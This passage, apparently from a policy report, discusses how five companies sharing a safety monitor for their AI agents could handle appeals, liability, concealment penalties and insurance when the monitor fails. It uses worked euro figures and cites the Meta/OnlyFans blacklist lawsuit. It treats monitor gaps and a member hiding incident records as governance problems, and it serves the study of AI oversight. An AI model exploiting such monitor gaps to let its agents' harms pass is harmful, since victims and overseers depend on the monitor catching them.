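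A US lawsuit shows why records matter when somebody alleges sabotage. Adult performers who worked with competitors of the subscription site OnlyFans claimed that the owners of OnlyFans had bribed employees of Meta, which runs Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that these employees had put them on a list of dangerous people and used GIFCT's database to spread the false entries to other platforms. In its *Order re Motions to Dismiss* (2022), the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the case proceed, though at that stage it had to assume that the allegations were true. It held that Section 230, a law that protects websites from many claims over what users post, didn't cover filters allegedly designed to suppress competition.

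The performers never proved their allegations. Meta (2024) denied that anyone had paid bribes or misused its terrorism tools, and the judge ruled for Meta and the companies behind OnlyFans in September 2024. According to *Class Action Alleges Meta, OnlyFans ‘Blacklisted’ Certain Adult Performers*, the judge wrote that the performers had "failed to find any proof", but also criticised Meta's "questionable recordkeeping" of its list. Better records could have exposed a scheme, if there was one, or let Meta clear itself sooner.

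A shared monitor would make appeals even harder, because an operator can delete a single hash but can't remove a single learned mistake from a trained model. If A wrongly blocks a chemistry student who then wins an appeal, A can unblock that account, but the other four companies' copies of the monitor will keep making the same mistake. A would have to send the corrected example to the operator, and someone other than the company that supplied the original label would need the authority to change that label.

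### Who should pay

EU law lets the victim claim compensation from A, but the members still have to decide who ultimately bears the cost. They could leave it with the deploying company, charge it to the operator, divide it equally or make each company pay for the harm investigators trace to it. The choice affects whether C reports its incidents and whether A keeps checking the monitor.

Suppose password theft costs victims €40 million a year across the five companies, €8 million at each. If C reported its 500 cases, the total would fall to €10 million, or €2 million at each company, but C would lose €12 million in business. A could also run a second monitor for €2 million a year, which would cut the harm from its own agents by €3 million. The table assumes that the operator recovers its costs through equal fees and that investigators have a 50% chance of tracing the harm to C. If they can't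 trace it, each deploying company pays for its own failures.

| Who pays | Extra cost to C if it withholds | A's saving from a second monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The deploying company | €6 million | €3 million |
| The operator, through equal fees | €6 million | €0.6 million |
| All members equally | €6 million | €0.6 million |
| Each by traced fault | €18 million | €1.9 million |

C has a financial reason to report only if withholding costs it more than €12 million. Of the four arrangements, only paying by traced fault can cost C that much, and only if the chance of tracing the harm is above 25%. The other three leave most of the damage with C's rivals.

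Making the deploying company pay for failures gives A the best reason to keep a second monitor. It also suits companies that mainly contribute data, since they don't have to pay for failures at other companies. A company with many agents might decide the monitor is too risky to use without its own checks, which would be a good result if it then ran those checks. But the rule also lets C stay silent while its rivals pay.

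If the operator has to pay when the monitor fails, it has a strong reason to test for gaps. It might also become too cautious, because it would pay for misses while the companies would lose the customers annoyed by false alarms. A non-profit with €5 million can't cover €40 million in claims, so victims may go unpaid unless its members guarantee the money.

Equal shares protect victims better, but they could drive away small companies. If E has 5% of the five companies' traffic, its own failures might cost about €2 million, yet it would pay €8 million. Dividing the cost in proportion to use would solve that problem. Sharing costs also gives members a reason to inspect each other, since C's silence costs the other four a total of €24 million. But it gives A little reason to check its own agents, because its rivals would receive four-fifths of the saving.

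Paying by traced fault has a weakness that the table doesn't show. Charging for every harmful example would encourage free-riding, because a company could avoid charges by contributing no data. Company D, for example, might hold back its unusual but honest data for fear of a bill. Companies should therefore pay for concealment and deliberate falsehoods but not for honest errors. This rule depends on audits to find withheld cases.

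In the table, A also no longer has a financial reason to add a second monitor, which would cost €2 million and save it only €1.9 million. Preventing losses is worth less to A because it expects to recover part of them from C. The members could fix this by barring A from recovering losses that a reasonable second monitor would have prevented. The second monitor would then save A the full €3 million.

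The best arrangement combines these rules. The deploying company compensates the victim promptly, then recovers the money from any member that concealed or falsified its records, except for losses the deploying company should have prevented itself. If nobody can trace the source of a large loss, the deploying company first pays a fixed amount, and the members divide the rest according to how much they use the monitor.

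They should also penalise concealment before it causes harm. If the deploying company normally pays for harm, C gains €6 million by withholding its cases, after counting its own extra losses. If auditors have a 20% chance of finding the withheld cases, the penalty must be at least €30 million to cancel that gain. A company might refuse to join if the penalty were that large, so the members could instead audit more often and set a lower one. With a 60% chance of discovery, €10 million would be enough.

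### Insurance and recovery between members

Insurance can pay victims when a company can't, but a shared monitor is awkward to insure. Suppose each of five companies has a 5% chance a year of a €10 million loss. If the losses are independent, an insurer covering all five will almost never have to pay €50 million in one year. If they all come from the same fault in a shared monitor, it has a 5% chance of paying that much. The average annual cost is €2.5 million in both cases, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve to cover the shared fault and will probably charge more or limit its cover.

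The US nuclear industry faces a similar problem, because the damage from one accident could exceed any single company's insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each operator of a large reactor buys its own insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, the operators of all such reactors contribute up to a fixed amount per reactor. AI companies could copy this structure, with individual policies for ordinary failures and a common fund for large ones. With a fixed limit, a small company would know the most it could lose by joining.

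Insurance can also weaken the reasons to be careful. If a policy covers all of A's losses and the premium never changes, A gains nothing from a second monitor. Insurers usually deal with this by making customers pay the first part of each loss and by charging careful ones less. They could give A a discount for running independent checks, or require C to let auditors search its incident records. They often refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing, so C itself might have to pay for its concealment.

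An insurer that has paid A's claim can normally take A's place and pursue whoever else was responsible. Without an agreement on this, one failure could lead five insurers to sue each other's customers, and companies that expect lawsuits from their partners tend to share less. The members could give up claims against each other for honest mistakes, keep them for concealment, and send disputes to an arbitrator with access to the sealed training records. They would need legal advice on the agreement itself. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warns that antitrust uncertainty can deter even useful cooperation between AI companies.
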